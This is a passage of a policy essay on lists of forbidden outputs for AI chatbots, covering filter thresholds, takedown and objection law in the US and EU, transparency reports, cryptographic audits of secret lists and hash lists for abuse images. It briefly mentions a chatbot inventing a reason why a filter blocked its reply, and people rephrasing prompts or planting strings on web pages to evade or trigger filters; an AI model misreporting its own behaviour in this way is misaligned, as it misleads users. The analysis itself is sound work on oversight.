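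Whether to raise the threshold depends on how much harm a missed output does. Suppose the operator in the first example raises it, so that the filter catches 80 recitals of the song instead of 95 and wrongly blocks 1,000 outputs instead of 10,000. The change prevents 9,000 wrongful blocks but misses 15 more recitals, so it is worthwhile unless one missed recital does more than 600 times as much harm as one wrongful block (9,000/15). A missed recital almost certainly doesn't do that much harm, but missed instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent easily could. The operator therefore shouldn't use one threshold for the whole list, and a registrant who wants a low one should have to show that the harm is severe.

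A trial run can find bad entries before they affect anyone. The software applies the new entry to live traffic and logs the matches without blocking them, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their filter. To be fairly confident that an entry wrongly matches fewer than one output in ten million, the operator needs about 30 million outputs without a wrongful match. A service with 100 million outputs a day produces that many in about seven hours, and a person only has to review the few that match. For an urgent claim, the operator could block and log at the same time.

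The log contains pieces of private conversations, so the operator should delete it soon afterwards. A good trial result can become outdated. If another Anna Keller wins an election, the dentist's entry will start to match news reports. The operator should therefore keep counting matches once the entry is live, and have someone check the entry if the number jumps.

Correcting an answer instead of blocking it does less harm when the filter is wrong, because the user still gets most of a harmless answer. If a filter finds a long quotation, it can have the model summarise the passage, as BloomScrub does. If it finds the accusation against the dentist, it can remove that sentence and leave her opening hours. The operator should say that it has changed the answer. Anthropic's practice of passing requests to a weaker model works on the same principle but suits only some entries, because a model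 that may lack the biology knowledge to be dangerous can still recite a song as well as a stronger one.

Software can also do part of the checking. In one version of Anthropic's weapons filter, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which made the final decision. The first classifier could therefore be oversensitive without causing many refusals. A copyright filter could work the same way, using word matching first and then a model to check whether the passage looks like part of a review.

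People can't review every block. If each of the 10,095 daily blocks in the first example took two minutes, the operator would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days for a single filter, and users would have to wait for answers they expect in seconds. The reviewers would also read many private conversations. Their time is better spent reviewing broad entries before activation, matches from trial runs, and complaints. The EU directive similarly lets software make the first decision about an upload, but if the uploader complains, a person has to review the decision and the owner has to justify the request for removal.

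## Telling those affected and hearing their objections

People can object to an entry only if they know about it. A 1998 US copyright law addressed this problem for websites by having the site tell the uploader, who can then answer the complaint. New laws on removing material still usually start from that procedure, but it works only when someone has uploaded the material.

### The sequence in section 512

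Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects a hosting service from damages for what its users upload, provided it handles complaints properly. If a record label objects to a video, the steps are:

1. The label sends a written notice to the site. It identifies the song and the video's location, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The site removes the video "expeditiously". The law doesn't set a number of hours.
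3. The site promptly takes reasonable steps to tell the uploader.
4. An uploader who disagrees can send a counter-notice. They must declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. They must also give their name, address and phone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The site sends the label a copy of the counter-notice and waits.
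6. The site restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the label reports that it has sued.

The site never has to decide who is right. If it follows the last four steps, the uploader can't hold it liable for the removal. This protection is a weak incentive to follow them, because most sites' terms already let them remove almost anything.

Uploaders with a good case may also stay silent, since a counter-notice gives their home address to an opponent who may sue. Urban and colleagues found that many services received few or no counter-notices. The wait can also make a successful objection useless. Channel 781 lost its council clips days before a local election, so even an immediate counter-notice would not have restored them in time.

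Search engines don't have to follow the same steps when they remove a link, because the page's owner usually isn't their customer. In this respect, a model's operator is more like a search engine than a video site.

### When nobody uploaded anything

When a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, nobody uploaded the blocked text, so the closest person to notify is the user who asked the question. That user may not know that a list was involved. With ChatGPT's blocked names, people worked out the cause only by comparing failures online. Asking the chatbot is also unreliable, because the model may have no information about why a filter stopped its reply and may invent a reason.

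People left out of an answer are even less likely to learn about the entry. If an operator blocks the full name of Anna Keller, the dentist in the earlier example, the chatbot also stops recommending a plumber with the same name. The plumber may never use a chatbot, and would probably attribute the lost customers to a slow month.

A website can restore a removed video, but a model's operator can only change the entry, which affects every later answer. One good objection can therefore help thousands of people, though each of them has little reason to make it. If an entry wrongly blocks 2,000 answers a month and each is worth $1 to the user, the yearly loss is $24,000, but hardly anyone would spend 20 minutes on a complaint to recover $1.

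### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, along with any copies they know to be identical. They have 48 hours from a valid request. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explains in its advice to victims that the law includes deepfakes made with AI.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly covers services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the act doesn't define "primarily", which leaves considerable uncertainty. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a legal guide for companies, the act also covers services that routinely publish or host nonconsensual intimate images, but not broadband or email providers.

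Some AI generators appear to be covered. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexualised image. FTC staff wrote in the template that they had "reason to believe" the tool was a covered platform. This is an enforcement agency's view, not a court ruling, and it concerns tools built to make such images. A general chatbot that makes pictures in private conversations fits the definition much less easily.

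Even for a covered generator, the 48-hour duty applies only to an existing image and its identical copies. A company could delete the reported picture and then generate a slightly different one from the same photograph. Other laws might forbid that, but the removal duty doesn't require the company to add the victim to a list of forbidden outputs.

The act has no counter-notice process and doesn't require platforms to tell uploaders about a removal. It protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but a platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. ZwillGen says the act gives little guidance on ambiguous cases. A platform with 48 hours to decide whether an adult performer consented to a picture will therefore probably remove it.

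A good reason not to copy section 512 here is that automatic restoration would force a victim to sue within about two weeks to keep an intimate picture offline. But a platform could keep the picture down while it heard the uploader's appeal, so this doesn't justify denying the uploader one.

Enforcement began on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for reporting platforms that ignored a valid removal request or had no way to submit one. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) publicised the site again in September. The site does not take complaints from people who think a platform removed a lawful picture.

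The FTC suggested in its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* that platforms share fingerprints of removed images with outside databases so that other platforms can block them. If an image was removed by mistake, the uploader could then find it blocked on services that had never received a complaint about it.

### The NO FAKES bills

The NO FAKES bills would create a federal right covering highly realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) would have required platforms that host users' uploads to remove a reported copy, block later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, and tell the uploader. The bill had no counter-notice process through which the uploader could object to the platform. If the uploader sued the complainant within 14 days, however, the platform could have restored the material without liability.

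The NO FAKES bill required uploaders to file a federal lawsuit within two weeks if they wanted their removed content restored. In *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, called this "an effective prohibition" on restoring an ordinary user's content. CCIA has an interest in the matter, since technology companies would pay for the filters, and it exaggerated the requirement by writing that the lawsuit had to prove the takedown notice false or deceptive. The bill required only that the uploader file in time. CCIA's main criticism is still fair, because very few people would start a federal lawsuit that quickly to save a parody.

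In May 2026 the sponsors introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), with a counter-notice. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's summary, treats this as the most significant change. The four procedures compare as follows:

| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES, 2025 | NO FAKES, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | As soon as feasible | As soon as feasible |
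| Copies | Only what the notice identifies | Known identical copies | Later uploads with the same fingerprint | Later uploads with the same fingerprint |
| Does the uploader get a notice? | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| How the uploader can object | Counter-notice | No set procedure | Lawsuit within 14 days | Counter-notice signed before a notary |
| Restoration | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues | Platform's choice | Platform's choice if the uploader sues | Platform's choice after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues |

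The new counter-notice is weaker than the one in section 512. The bill's procedure applies only if the platform "opts" to restore the content, and it sets a minimum wait but no maximum, so a platform that never restores anything would keep its protection. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, writes that the content is restored if nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill does not require this.

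Objecting is also harder than complaining. The complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary. Both risk a $25,000 penalty for a knowingly false statement. The uploader must also supply an address and phone number, which the platform passes on to the complainant. An anonymous satirist might reasonably decide not to object over one video.

A person whose request a model refuses could not use this procedure. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a caricature of a senator, and it refuses because the senator's face is on its list. Under the bill, only the party that placed the material on the service can file a counter-notice, and nobody placed anything. The objector must also identify the removed material and say where it appeared, but the caricature was never made. If the generator had made it and the user had posted it on a video site,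 the user could object to its removal there.

The bill protects general-purpose generators from liability for the copies people make with them, unless the product mainly exists to imitate particular people without permission or its maker advertises it for that. An operator of a general image generator would therefore have no duty under the bill to block the senator's face. If it blocked the face anyway, it would be following its own policy, and the bill's procedure for objections wouldn't apply.

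Supporters of the NO FAKES Act have a strong case for quick removal. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, gives the example of a Baltimore school principal whose voice appeared in a fake recording full of racist remarks. A recording like that can ruin someone in a day. The bill's supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, YouTube and OpenAI. The sponsors responded to the main criticism of the 2025 bill and kept exclusions for news, satire and parody.

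The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, unanimously, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. But Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that those with concerns thought the issues could be resolved before the full Senate voted. The text that the committee sent to the full Senate on June 24 still leaves it to the platform to restore removed material. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

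### Complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a removal without risking a lawsuit. A hosting service that restricts a user's post generally has to send them a statement of reasons explaining what it did, the facts and rule behind the decision, whether it used software, and how to appeal. On all but the smallest platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't leave the answer entirely to software. Someone whose report the platform rejected can complain in the same way.

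A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

Users have appealed about 165 million moderation decisions to platforms since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't be the only judge of its own refusals.

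The duty to give reasons also fits chatbots poorly, because it covers information the user provided, whereas a filter blocks answers the model writes. An operator could still choose to give reasons in the same form.

### Delisting without the publisher

Search delisting is closer to an entry on a model's list, because it changes what people find without deleting the source. When a search engine accepts a request under the right to be forgotten, it stops showing a page in searches for the person's name, but other searches can still find the page. Google decides each request first, and has refused to delist roughly half of the web addresses people have submitted. A person it turns down can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

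In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who want a search engine to delist a page as inaccurate must supply evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate. But the search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts or arrange a debate with the publisher, so a newspaper may never get the chance to show documents proving that its article is true.

Google has told website owners when it delists their pages, but this can help them undo the delisting. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority ordered it to stop, because an owner could republish the article at a new address and return it to the search results. An operator would face the same problem if it told a gossip site that the dentist had asked it to block a story. It could instead ask the publisher for evidence without revealing who had complained, but a careful publisher could often guess.

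### A workable procedure for models

A procedure for models can take the statement of reasons from EU law and the exchange between the two sides from section 512. It also needs a way to represent people who don't know the entry exists. Operators can take the following steps without a new law, though they would have more reason to do so if a law required them.

The filter's software, rather than the model, should tell the user that an entry blocked the answer, what kind of entry it was, and how to object. It should also give the user a reference number. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, the FTC asked platforms to number takedown requests so that everyone involved can tell they are discussing the same one.

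When a song is blocked, the message can name it. In the dentist's case, the message should mention only a rule about personal allegations, because anything more specific would repeat the accusation. The software for these messages is cheap, but the messages help people who want to get around the filter. Someone looking for weapons instructions could rephrase a request until the message disappeared. For dangerous subjects, the operator should therefore say only that a safety rule applied.

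**Objections from users and namesakes.** Any user who meets a refusal should be able to object without explaining why they wanted the answer. So should anyone who shares a listed name or whose own work the entry blocks. The plumber should be able to verify her identity and ask privately whether an entry affects her name. The operator would then have to handle more identity documents, and a hostile namesake might use the same process to discover the dentist's request. Hiding who requested the entry and why would reduce that risk but not remove it.

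Objections would cost a noticeable amount of staff time. The filter in the previous section wrongly blocked about 10,000 answers a day. If users objected to 0.5% of them, about the rate at which uploaders dispute YouTube's automated claims, the operator would get 50 objections a day. CCIA estimated that processing a takedown notice takes 15 to 30 minutes and costs $9 to $30. At that price, the objections would cost

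50 × $9 × 365 ≈ $164,000 to 50 × $30 × 365 ≈ $548,000

a year. The real cost could be much lower, because 50 objections to one entry need only one careful review.

An advocate should argue against broad entries on behalf of people who will never hear about them. The US court that approves secret surveillance is a partial precedent, since it can appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy when the target isn't there. The advocate would see the proposed entry and the results of its trial run, and could ask the operator to narrow the entry.

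If a review takes two hours, one advocate could handle about 800 entries a year. That would be enough for an operator that accepts 10,000 entries a year, 5% of them broad. An operator that accepts a million, with the same share broad, would need more than 60 advocates, so it would have to limit broad entries or charge large registrants for the reviews. The operator shouldn't be able to dismiss an advocate for objecting too often. Several operators could fund an independent office together, but this would give more people access to confidential claims.

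The registrant should have seven days to answer an objection, and the operator another seven to decide. If the registrant doesn't answer, the operator should normally suspend the entry, much as YouTube releases a claim if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. But it shouldn't suspend an entry about weapons or intimate images just because the registrant didn't answer. Seven days is harder on a songwriter who is ill than on a label with a legal department, so the operator should allow one extension.

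The operator should pass on the objector's arguments but not their address. Withholding the address protects critics, but makes it harder for the registrant to tell whether the objector is the person who has been harassing them. Whoever loses should be able to appeal to an outside reviewer, and the operator should pay for the appeal unless it is plainly abusive.

Someone whom a chatbot accuses of a serious crime should get the immediate, temporary block described earlier, but shouldn't be able to renew it by filing the same claim again. Even so, a false claim could block answers for up to two weeks, which is long enough to hide a true story before an election. If the claim comes from a candidate or concerns a matter of public debate, a person should review it within 48 hours.

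Every entry should have an expiry or review date, because the facts behind it can change. The dentist may be convicted, a song's copyright will run out, and a company may sell its characters. The NO FAKES bill similarly limits rights over a dead person's voice and likeness. They would last ten years, then continue in five-year periods up to a limit of 70 years if the owner showed recent public use. Owners of a film star's rights may find this easy to show, because the U.S. Senate sponsors' draft amendment would count having a recognisable recording or film on sale as use.

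These are reasonable starting points for a model's list:

| Entry | What the refusal should tell the user | When the entry ends |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation against a private person | A rule about personal allegations applied | After two years, unless the person renews it |
| Song or article | The title of the registered work | When copyright ends, with ownership confirmed every five years |
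| Living person's face or voice | A rule about likenesses applied | After five years, unless the person renews it |
| Dangerous subject | A safety rule applied | No automatic end, but experts review it every year |
| Emergency entry | The kind of rule that applied | After 14 days, unless the registrant supplies evidence |

With 10,000 accusation entries, a two-year term would mean about 5,000 renewals a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,250 hours, somewhat less than one full-time job. The more serious problem is that if people forget to renew, the accusation could come back. The operator should send reminders well in advance and accept a one-line reply if nothing has changed. When an entry ends, the operator should test the old prompts again, since a newer model may no longer make the accusation.

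## Publishing and auditing a list that must stay partly secret

If an operator agreed to stop its chatbot from accusing Anna Keller, the dentist, of insurance fraud, and then published its whole list, anyone could look her up and read the accusation. People could also learn from the list which phrases to avoid when they ask about weapons, and which strings to plant on a web page to make a chatbot stop. But if the operator publishes nothing, outsiders can't find its mistakes or tell whether it accepted a senator's request and turned down the same request from a shop assistant.

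### A secret list that leaked

In March 2009, WikiLeaks published about 2,400 web addresses that it presented as a secret Australian blacklist. The Australian Communications and Media Authority kept such a list for makers of filtering software, and the government was proposing a nationwide internet filter. Many of the addresses clearly led to child pornography, but an AP story in the Taipei Times (2009) reported that the list also included a dental surgery, a kennel, online poker sites and a school cafeteria consultancy.

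A manager at the surgery first heard about this from a newspaper reporter. She said ACMA confirmed that the surgery's site was on its blacklist but gave no explanation. About a year earlier, hackers had temporarily redirected the site's visitors to an adult website. If that is why ACMA listed it, the entry may have been reasonable at first, and the mistake was keeping it after the surgery got its site back.

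The government denied that the leaked list was ACMA's, as Gelineau reported in *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (2009). Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, agreed in *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* that it probably wasn't an exact copy, because it had more entries than ACMA had reported. But the number of addresses added in each period closely followed ACMA's own figures, so it may have been ACMA's list with extra entries from a filter company or from earlier versions. Some of the obvious mistakes may therefore not have been ACMA's.

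ACMA's published figures helped outsiders check where the list came from, but they hadn't revealed the dental surgery's entry, because totals count a dentist's site and a site full of abuse images alike. Site owners couldn't appeal against an entry even if they learned of it.

The minister responsible, Stephen Conroy, called the leak "grossly irresponsible" because ACMA's list included addresses of sites showing child sexual abuse and sexual violence, according to iTnews' *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*. He had a good point, as the leak that exposed the mistake about the surgery also showed everyone where to find the abuse. The OpenNet Initiative reported that ACMA had blacklisted some WikiLeaks pages for linking to sites on Denmark's blacklist, though ACMA later said none remained on its list. If ACMA had told the surgery about its entry, or let an independent reviewer check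 a sample, someone could have found the mistake without publishing any addresses.

### Lumen and a record for AI models

Lumen, the Harvard archive of removal requests, gives outsiders a more orderly way to see what a company removes. It records, almost in real time, changes Google makes to its search results in response to legal demands about copyright and some other matters. Because the archive keeps the requests themselves, Urban and colleagues could look for bad requests, which they could not have found in Google's totals. As of late 2024, Lumen did not cover privacy requests, because publishing them raises complications.

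Jonathan Zittrain, whose name ChatGPT wouldn't write, wants a comparable record for AI models. In his essay about the block, he argues that operators should disclose their individual interventions because these can be social and moral judgments as well as technical fixes. In his example, a user who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 can't tell whether the operator left the answer alone, corrected inaccuracies in it, or changed it under pressure from the Chinese government. Zittrain got straightforward accounts of the massacre from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, but noted that answers could vary by person or region.

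The argument is strongest if most people rely on two or three models, since one hidden change would reach almost everyone. Zittrain accepts that if people use many different models, each bad answer will do less harm, though it will be harder to correct in one place. He also thinks operators can disclose their interventions with safeguards against misuse, but he doesn't explain how in the essay.

Besides what Lumen records, a record for models would have to show what rule the operator made from each request and how much that rule has blocked since. A researcher using Lumen can often open the page named in a notice and judge the complaint, but can't open a blocked answer.

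### What OpenAI and Google report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish regular reports on their moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It doesn't list the later Sora 2. Together with the figures on user data in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it shows which outside requests OpenAI counts in public:

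| Outside request | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| A government wants a user's data | 794 requests in January–June 2026, including 28 emergencies |
| An authority in an EU country issues a binding order under the DSA | None received in 2025 |
| An EU user or official body reports illegal content | Yearly figures, by type of alleged violation |
| A government asks OpenAI to remove content, other than by a DSA order | No count on its transparency page |
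| A person asks OpenAI to keep their data out of ChatGPT's answers | No count on its transparency page |

OpenAI does accept the uncounted requests. According to its instructions for Brazilian election officials, its government portal has one path for requesting user data and another for requesting content removal. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI also invites people to ask that inaccurate, excessive or outdated information about them stop appearing in answers. These requests are the most likely to create entries on a forbidden-output list.

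The published figures are also easy to misread. OpenAI received 146 "content requests" in the first half of 2026, but it uses that term for demands, such as search warrants, that seek what users typed or received, not for government requests to remove content. Its count of orders includes only those issued under two articles of the DSA. The total for 2025 was zero, even though the Munich court banned the reproduction of song lyrics that November.

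Response times can mislead too. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for every subcategory and publishes the median of those, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose a category has two subcategories, and OpenAI handles 1,000 reports in the first in an hour each and two reports in the second in 99 hours each. The published figure would be 50 hours, although OpenAI handled almost all the reports in one hour.

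Even careful readers of these reports would not discover a filter on someone's name. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists among the company's tools, but the enforcement actions it describes concern accounts, shared content, search results, GPTs and forum posts, not the model's own answers. OpenAI also says its staff may filter web domains that people report, so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources in future answers. This is useful against hoaxes, but a company could report a competitor's website, and the competitor might never find out.

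Google publishes more detail, but its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, not the Gemini chatbot. In the first half of 2025, authorities in EU countries sent Google 36 removal orders, all for YouTube and 19 of them from Romania. Google also received about 1.7 million notices of illegal content. Only 28 came from trusted flaggers, which are expert bodies recognised by national regulators. Services must give their notices priority. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports and can lose their status if their notices are inaccurate, according to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026).

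The figures for Google Maps show what an outsider can learn from such detail. Google received 930,825 defamation notices about Maps, most of them probably about customer reviews. It took 919,363 actions against Maps content that it considered illegal, and handled about two thirds of all Maps notices with no human involvement. These figures suggest that complaining about a bad review usually works, which people who rely on those reviews would want to know. They don't give an acceptance rate, because one notice can lead to several actions.

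Google also publishes worldwide data on government removal requests, a kind of disclosure that Meta's Oversight Board has called for. In *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, Maynard, a main author of the Greater China section of Google's report for ten years, describes data covering 160 countries and 42 products. The data show who asked, the stated reason, and whether Google removed each item on legal grounds, removed it under its own policies or left it up. Google's *Government requests to remove content* includes informal requests as well as court orders. It doesn't make clear whether requests to change Gemini's answers count, though the same format would suit those requests well.

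### Apple's two-source rule

Even with better reports, outsiders would have to trust the operator's account of a list they can't see. In August 2021, Apple tried to reduce the need for such trust when it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage.

Apple couldn't check the fingerprints for such a list itself. In the United States, only one non-governmental organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), may legally possess the images. Apple (2021) therefore assumed that a child-safety organisation might supply the fingerprint of an innocent picture, either by mistake or because someone had coerced it. The plan had these steps:

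1. At least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, independently give Apple their fingerprints.
2. Apple keeps only the fingerprints that organisations in at least two jurisdictions have supplied.
3. Apple encrypts this list and builds it into its operating system, so that every user in the world gets the same one.
4. Apple publishes a root hash, a short code computed from the whole encrypted list. If anyone changes an entry, the code changes too. Users can compare the published code with the one on their phone.
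5. An outside auditor checks that the list contains exactly the shared fingerprints. The organisations confirm what they sent, and Apple proves on its own premises that it combined the lists correctly. The auditor doesn't need to see the images or the raw fingerprints.

If a government forced one organisation to add a protest poster, Apple would discard it unless an organisation in another country had also supplied it. But this rule would also discard correct entries. If one organisation has a million fingerprints, another has 600,000, and 400,000 are in both lists, Apple's list would leave out the 800,000 that only one of them had. The rule also works only if the organisations are independent. If they copy from each other, one mistake can appear in both lists. Two friendly governments could also have the same poster added to both.

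Apple paused the plan after a month of protests and abandoned it in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). An Apple director explained why in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reproduced in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. The director wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. The director also argued that a tool for finding one kind of content could create demand to search for others, including political activity, and that other countries could require their own versions. The letter also mentioned innocent parents who had got into trouble on other platforms over ordinary pictures of their babies.

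Most of these objections concern private photos and apply less to an output filter, because the operator's servers already process everything the model writes. The worry about expansion still applies, because the two-source rule controls which fingerprints get onto one list but can't stop an operator under pressure from changing the rule or adding another list.

An operator could use the rule for fingerprints of abuse images, because several organizations collect these fingerprints. The rule would be useless for Keller or an independent songwriter, because nobody else has a reason to submit the same entry.

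### Proving what isn't on the list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer developed ways for the public to check systems like Apple's without seeing the list. Their protocols can prove that outside groups approve the list and that a particular lawful item isn't on it, and can eventually notify users of false matches.

In a simple form of certification, several groups examine the list in confidence, and each digitally signs a code computed from the whole list. Anyone can check the signatures. If the operator secretly adds an entry, the code changes and the signatures no longer match. An AI operator could ask a civil liberties organisation, a writers' union and a consumer group to sign. These groups would see some very private requests, so the operator would need to choose ones that registrants also trust.

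Proving that something isn't on a secret list sounds harder. Suppose a news agency wants proof that an operator hasn't listed its photograph of a wounded child in a war. A general method in *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) uses neighbours in a sorted list:

1. The operator turns each entry into a number with a hash function and sorts the numbers. Suppose they are 12, 31, 58 and 90.
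2. It records the neighbouring pairs, (12, 31), (31, 58) and (58, 90), and publishes a short code that commits it to them.
3. The agency's photograph has the number 40. The operator reveals the pair (31, 58) and proves that it is one of the pairs behind the published code.
4. Since 31 and 58 are neighbours, no entry lies between them, so the photograph isn't on the list.

A dishonest operator could commit to (31, 58) and also to (31, 40) and (40, 58), so the certifying groups have to check that the pairs form a single chain. Real hash numbers are far longer, and nobody can turn one back into a photograph. Names are easier to discover, because someone could compute the number for every name in a phone book and look for 31 or 58. To prevent this, the operator could scramble the numbers with a secret key, but it would then have to prove that it had used the key honestly.

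The operator should limit who can get these proofs and what they cover. If anyone could get a proof that an unlisted person isn't on the list, the lack of one for Anna Keller would reveal that she is. The operator could offer proofs only for published works and to people asking about themselves.

Notifying users of false matches matters because a company may prefer not to admit them. An AI operator could tell a user a few days later that a filter had blocked their answer by mistake. The delay would make it harder to work out the list by trying one prompt after another, but by then the answer might no longer be useful.

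Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about either the list or the software that uses it. The software is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Apple's system, part of which would have run on users' phones, where researchers could inspect it. A chatbot's filter runs on the operator's servers, so the operator could certify one list and apply another. The neighbour proof also covers only exact entries. A filter that blocks near matches could still stop the news photograph if the list contained a similar picture. The proof doesn't work at all for a classifier for nerve agents, because a classifier has no entries to sort.

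### Audits and test queries

An auditor with access to the operator's servers can examine the software directly. From January 2027, EU law will require OpenAI to accept yearly independent audits of ChatGPT and give regulators access to data, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. These rules apply because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, the first chatbot in that category, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). ChatGPT's search features had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

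These audits may reveal little about individual entries. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) lists the duties auditors tested at the social network, such as handling notices, giving reasons for restrictions and hearing complaints. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a good complaints procedure and still miss a wrong name on its list.

An audit should therefore include a random sample of entries, as outside auditors have already done with fingerprints of child-abuse images. If 2% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one of them is

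1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

For each entry in the sample, the auditor would read the request and the evidence, then look at the outputs it recently blocked. A random sample could easily miss a few entries added as favours among thousands of legitimate ones, so the auditor should also check whether the operator accepts requests from politicians, advertisers and business partners more often, or faster, than similar requests from other people.

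Outsiders can run tests without the operator's permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful answers through OpenAI's EU system. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used only one account, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. But anyone can repeat it, and it measures what a user experiences.

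Test queries work best when the tester knows what to look for. Users discovered the block on the name David Mayer by chance, and a systematic search would have required trying millions of names. An auditor who has seen the list can test specific entries in the app, through the API and from different countries. They can also try lawful requests that an entry might block, such as a review that quotes a registered song. They should use ordinary accounts and not warn the operator, because an operator that knows about the test could loosen its filters for the auditor.

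### A public record for one entry

Google's *What is a content removal request?* sorts requesters into ten categories. A public record can use categories like these to describe a registrant without naming them. This is what an operator might publish about Keller's entry after six months, and what it might show only to the auditor. The numbers continue the earlier example, in which the filter blocked 45 accusations and about 100 harmless answers a month.

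| | Public record | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant | Private person | Anna Keller, with proof of identity |
| Legal basis | Inaccurate personal data | Her request and evidence |
| Type of match | Classifier for one allegation about one person | The name, the allegation and the threshold |
| Territory | EU | Her country and town |
| Dates | Added in early 2026, ends in early 2028 unless renewed | Exact dates |
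| Answers blocked | 500 to 1,000 | 870 |
| Wrongly blocked | About 69% of a reviewed sample | The sampled answers, without users' details |
| Objections | Fewer than five | Three, with the arguments on both sides |
| Reversals | One, after which the operator narrowed the entry | The old and new wording |

A reader of the public column couldn't identify Keller but could see that most of the blocks were mistakes, and could ask the operator to narrow the entry further. The operator might reply that the entry stops 45 false accusations a month, and people could then argue about whether that justifies the mistaken blocks.

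The rounding is meant to prevent people from being identified. If a newspaper had reported in February that a chatbot was accusing an Irish dentist of fraud, an exact date and the word "Ireland" could identify her. For rare kinds of request, the operator may have to combine several entries into one line. It shouldn't do this for government bodies, because a combined line could hide the only ministry that asked for anything that year. A registered song needs little secrecy, so its record can include the title and the owner. For a weapons entry, the operator should publish the kind of registrant and the totals, but show the wording and the threshold only to the auditor.

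## Safety lists kept by specialist bodies

Charities and industry groups keep long safety lists, which dozens of companies apply without assessing each entry themselves. These lists are the closest precedent for letting outside experts add safety entries to an AI model's list.

### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. Only its assessors can add a fingerprint to its list. They look at every image or video, decide whether it is criminal under UK law, and put it in one of three categories of severity. A separate team reviews their assessments. By the end of 2025 the list contained 3,224,085 fingerprints, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The assessors added 317,101 items that year.

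Older teenagers are among the hardest cases, because an assessor often can't tell a 17-year-old from an adult by looking. A UK government database helps by showing whether someone has already identified the victim. This makes the list more accurate, but it also makes the charity partly dependent on the state for its evidence.

More than 200 companies and other organisations belong to the IWF, but only 54 subscribed to its fingerprint lists in 2025. Its other lists for members include web addresses and offenders' code words.

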